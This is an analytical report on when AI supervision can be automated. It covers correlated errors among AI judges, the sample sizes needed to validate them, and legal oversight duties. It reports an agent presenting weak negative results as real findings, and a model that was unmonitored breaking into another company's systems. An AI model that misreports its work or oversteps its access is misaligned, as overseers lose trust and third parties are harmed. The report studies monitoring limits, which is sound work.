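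*SynthAVE* (2026) measured such correlations among 21 versions of AI judges that checked product information in online shops. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 across nine judges. The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults.

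| Correlation between errors | Faults that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.34 (different families in *SynthAVE*) | 4.1% |
| 0.39 (average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 0.53 (same family in *SynthAVE*) | 5.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* to about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of judges as correlated as those 21 would be equivalent to only 2.8. The panel of 21 was still more accurate than any single judge in it, and adding a judge from a new model family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

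In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where the reference label had none. However, faulty reference labels would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, so people should re-examine such items before blaming the judges.

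The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the easiest to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, their errors are identical whether or not it happens. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the unpredictability of the events rather than shared blind spots.

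More capable models may not be better at catching each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so the number they share could still fall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder for another model to catch.

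Errors that two checkers share are hard to find because the checkers agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this by pairing each claim with its logical opposite. For example, a model that accepts both "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge did not open in 1932" must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be shown without knowing when the bridge opened. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the same false date.

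The researchers also tested probes of models' internal activity. Probes on different models made errors that were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, and harder to detect. So a developer that uses probes as an early layer of monitoring, as OpenAI does, can't assume they will catch what other AI checks miss.

A human checker can be valuable even if a model is more accurate. Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of faults and a person misses 20%, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.1. Together they miss 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for two AI checkers that each miss 10% and have an error correlation of 0.5. This advantage depends on the person working independently. If the person sees the AI's verdict first and tends to accept it, the correlation might rise to 0.4. The pair would then miss 6.8%, more than the two AI checkers.

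## What the remaining human tasks imply for the timing of automated supervision

People still write standards, settle disputes and check samples of AI work, but these tasks delay automated supervision only if it can't go ahead without them. One view is that the tasks will cause real delays, because AI is still poor at work that requires judgement. A second is that they will shrink to checking a small sample, which costs about the same however much work AI does. A third is that companies will automate supervision whether or not anyone has checked it adequately.

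### Who holds each position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, come closest to the first position. They argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, even if its capabilities improve much faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. But they don't treat bottlenecks as permanent. If clinical trials slow down new drugs, for example, they want to ask how to speed up the trials.

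The second position appears mostly in writing about annotation and grading. Nakamura and colleagues want people to label a small random sample and then review only the texts on which models disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, a 2026 paper on exams that AI conducts and grades, argues that human examiners are unreliable too, so any examiner should be "validated, not verified". That means testing the examiner on a sample instead of checking every mark.

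Catalini and colleagues predict the third outcome and warn against it. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short code. Agents now take on longer tasks that are much harder to check, but the competitive pressure to use them remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up AI research. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI. Mowshowitz expects this to end very badly if it happens quickly, but thinks AI developers could still choose to stop.

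### Where agents lack judgement

The best evidence for the first position comes from attempts to automate research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power.

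The researchers did this for two papers. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both results, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as real findings. It also left more than half of its model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

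The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that models may be able to judge research before they can do it well, which would be good news for automated supervision. However, the rejections alone are weak evidence for this, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

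METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested models on tasks closer to supervision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer could therefore automate running and grading existing tests and still need people to invent new ones. This would delay automated supervision if each new model had abilities that the old tests didn't cover.

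These results show a gap between checkable and open-ended work. They don't show that the gap is growing, because that would require similar tests at different times. Kapoor worked on both the essay and the research experiment, so the two aren't independent. Two papers are also a very small sample, and both sets of authors knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.

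### A sample of 3,000 cases

The second position has a simple statistical basis. Suppose an automated judge is wrong on a share p of cases, and people check n cases chosen at random. The probability that they find no errors is

(1 − p)^n

If this probability is below 5%, a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is lower than p. Setting it to exactly 5% gives the upper bound

p ≈ 3 / n

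Showing with 95% confidence that a judge is wrong at most 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. If each case takes a person an hour, that is 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The table shows the human work for other bounds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

| Highest plausible error rate | Cases to check, with no errors found | Years of work at one hour per case |
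|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 15 |
| One in a million | 3,000,000 | 1,500 |

The formula doesn't depend on how many cases the judge handles, so the same 3,000 checks would be 3% of 100,000 cases or 0.003% of 100 million.

To pass reliably, a judge needs a true error rate well below the bound. A judge with a true error rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error, and one with a rate of 0.01% would still fail about a quarter of the time. If people find one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a developer that wants to allow for one error would need to check about 4,700 cases to meet the same bound.

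### Disputed labels, rare failures and new models

The calculation assumes that people can recognise an error. Suppose 2% of their reference labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the judge. A flawless judge would then appear to make about 60 errors in 3,000 cases, and the upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Experts could correct simple slips by rechecking those 60 cases, but they would miss cases where both the judge and the label were wrong unless they also rechecked cases where the two agreed.

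A second look may not help where experts disagree for good reasons. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 graders in computing courses who shared a rubric but agreed barely more often than chance would predict. They were inconsistent even when regrading work they had graded before. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions about the same papers. A judge that perfectly matched one committee would appear wrong about a quarter of the time by the other's standard. An error rate of 0.1% means little for such work until someone decides which standard should count.

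Random samples also tend to miss rare cases, and Nakamura and colleagues note that a growing body of text keeps producing new borderline cases. A judge can have a low error rate and still be useless. If one AI action in 1,000 breaks the rules, a judge that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The more important measure is the share of violations that the judge misses. To show that this share is at most 1%, the judge would have to catch every violation in a test of about 300. At one violation per 1,000 actions, people would have to read about 300,000 random actions to find that many. Planting 300 violations would be quicker, but would cover only the kinds of failure that people had foreseen.

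Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how severe the errors are. A judge that is wrong on 0.1% of ten million actions makes 10,000 mistakes. That may be acceptable if each one leaves a typo in an internal report, but not if some of them let an agent delete a customer's records.

The sample also goes out of date when the developer changes the rubric, the judge or the model under supervision. If a developer replaces its model every two months and checks 3,000 cases each time, the checks take 18,000 hours a year, the work of nine full-time reviewers. Even at the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered attorneys, this would cost $7.2 million a year. Anthropic spent over a thousand times as much on computing in a single quarter. With 100 reviewers, each round would take less than a week. Repeated checks are therefore unlikely to delay a large developer by much on short tasks with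 clear standards.

But one sample rarely covers everything. A developer that wanted the same bound for each of 50 professions would need 900,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 450 full-time reviewers. Long tasks are even harder to check, because the experts took days to review one of the research papers. At 24 hours per paper, 3,000 papers would take 72,000 hours, and there may not be enough specialists to read them. A looser bound of 5% would need only 60 papers and 1,440 hours, but it would allow up to one wrong verdict in 20. The second position is therefore convincing for short, common tasks, but the first fits long, open-ended ones better.

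### Consistency on easy questions

A sample that tests each case once measures the average error rate, but some jobs fail if a model makes even one mistake. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

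The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models managed this for only 86% of the groups on average. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it would get 16 in a row right with a probability of

0.97^16 ≈ 61%

The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on certain questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Running a judge several times can reveal only the inconsistent failures.

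Models that passed one case also sometimes failed a similar one. When one of the 12 best models failed any of the four variants in a group, it usually failed only one. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so comparing several models might not have exposed the error.

Supervising a long task may require many correct verdicts. If a monitor judges 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10%, assuming the errors are independent. A developer should therefore set an error limit for the whole task and use it to calculate the limit for each step.

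The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, gave the models no tools, and found that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the main questions correctly, below the best models' single-try score, and nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 tries.

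People and models found different subjects difficult, however. In the larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and procedures (76%) and best on images (84%). On the final set, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on images. Because the sets differ, only the order of subjects within each can be compared. The difference in order suggests that people who check AI work could add most by looking at images, while models check the calculations.

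The study also shows how easily researchers can leave grading to models. A Gemini model graded all the answers. A Claude model then reviewed answers marked wrong, from every question and model, and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. But this check didn't cover the answers Gemini had accepted, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

### METR's estimate of faster research

Automated AI research could bring better judges sooner, but it would also leave less time to check each new model. The most detailed outside study of this speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

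METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

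METR's best guess is that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if progress doubled, Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

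Anthropic had earlier expected bottlenecks to slow research more. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or roughly a 40-fold gain. In a simple model where AI speeds up only part of the work, and does so 40-fold, progress merely doubles if about half of the work isn't sped up at all. Redwood's author doubted the estimate and expected 40 times faster labour to speed up progress by much more than a factor of two. METR's later finding supports that doubt, though productivity may have risen in the meantime and not all of the acceleration came from AI.

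Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that AI could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that progress carries over to the parts of research that are hard to check. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found it a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's finding of faster progress and Kapoor and colleagues' claim of a widening gap can therefore both be true.

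The study also offers some support for the third position, because the outside check took much longer than the intervals at which developers now release models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had in mid-July, and METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

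Research had continued while people were still working out whether a threshold applied. OpenAI's incident in July, when an unmonitored model broke into another company's systems, is a clearer case of work going ahead without adequate checks. But OpenAI also scrapped a model's release over safety concerns, so competition doesn't always override safety. Catalini and colleagues' prediction seems most likely to come true where checks are slow, outsiders can't see the evidence, and the harm from a mistake would fall on others.

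### Legal deadlines and technical progress

The law may require people to stay involved in a task after models can do it, or allow automation before they can. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, exam grading and credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be aware that they may be tempted to trust the system too much. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

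The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates don't indicate when models will be good enough to do the oversight. A company could automate its oversight of a hiring system in 2026 and have to bring people back at the end of 2027.

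The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. A company could let a system handle routine cases while trained staff monitor it, check samples and step in when necessary. The rules are stricter for identifying people from biometric data such as their faces, and two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The duty applies to high-risk systems in use and doesn't require people to grade a chatbot's answers during training, so it will do little to delay the automated grading that developers already rely on most.

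Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits them. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

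European data protection authorities expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so token approval isn't enough. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an AI judge could count as the decision-maker if the people who receive its verdicts almost always follow them.

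A duty to review individual decisions can take far more human time than checking a validation sample, because the work grows with the number of cases. If a bank refuses 100,000 loans and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews take nearly 17,000 hours. If only the 2% of applicants who object get a review, they take about 330 hours. Checking a sample of 3,000 refusals would take 500 hours, but it wouldn't satisfy an applicant's right to have a person look at their own case. Better models can't remove the need for these individual reviews, though they could reduce the number of people who object.

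### Which tasks are closest to automation

Supervision tasks look most ready to automate when people can find a judge's mistakes with little effort and a missed mistake does limited harm. The table lists tasks from most to least ready. This order is a judgement based on the evidence, and tasks next to each other could easily swap places.

| Supervision task | What should be in place before people step back |
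|---|---|
| Grading code, proofs and other work with automatic tests | Hidden tests that the model hasn't trained on, and checks for solutions that exploit a flaw in the test |
| Applying specific criteria to common, low-risk cases | A sample of the current model's work with an acceptable error rate for each criterion, and a new sample after each change |
| Sorting monitoring alerts and stopping clear violations | Planted failures, human reading of some dismissed cases, and actions that people can easily reverse |
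| Drafting rubrics and test scenarios | Good examples from experts, who list the essential requirements before they see the draft |
| Judging long, open-ended work | Agreement among experts on what counts as good, and blind tests showing that the judge comes close to them on new work |
| Inventing evaluations for new abilities and risks | Repeated trials in which experts find the AI-designed evaluations useful and the evaluations expose failures that existing ones miss |
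| Settling disputes about values and changing the standard | A decision by people with the necessary authority to delegate the choice, and a way for those affected to challenge it |
| Taking responsibility for a release or a serious decision about a person | Legal permission, and an organisation that remains liable for the result |

More capable models would help most with the fifth and sixth tasks. They would help less with the last two, where the people affected may want a human decision even if a model would be more accurate. Sorting alerts is high in the table because developers already automate it at a scale that people could not match. But sorting alerts that could lead to a catastrophe if missed belongs much lower.

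Developers may not follow this order. A model that drafts evaluations saves expensive expert time, so a company might use it before anyone has shown that the evaluations catch new problems. The company could reduce the risk by running the AI-designed evaluations alongside human ones for several model releases and recording which failures each set finds. It should stop paying for the human set only if the AI-designed set keeps finding the same serious failures, including some that nobody planted.
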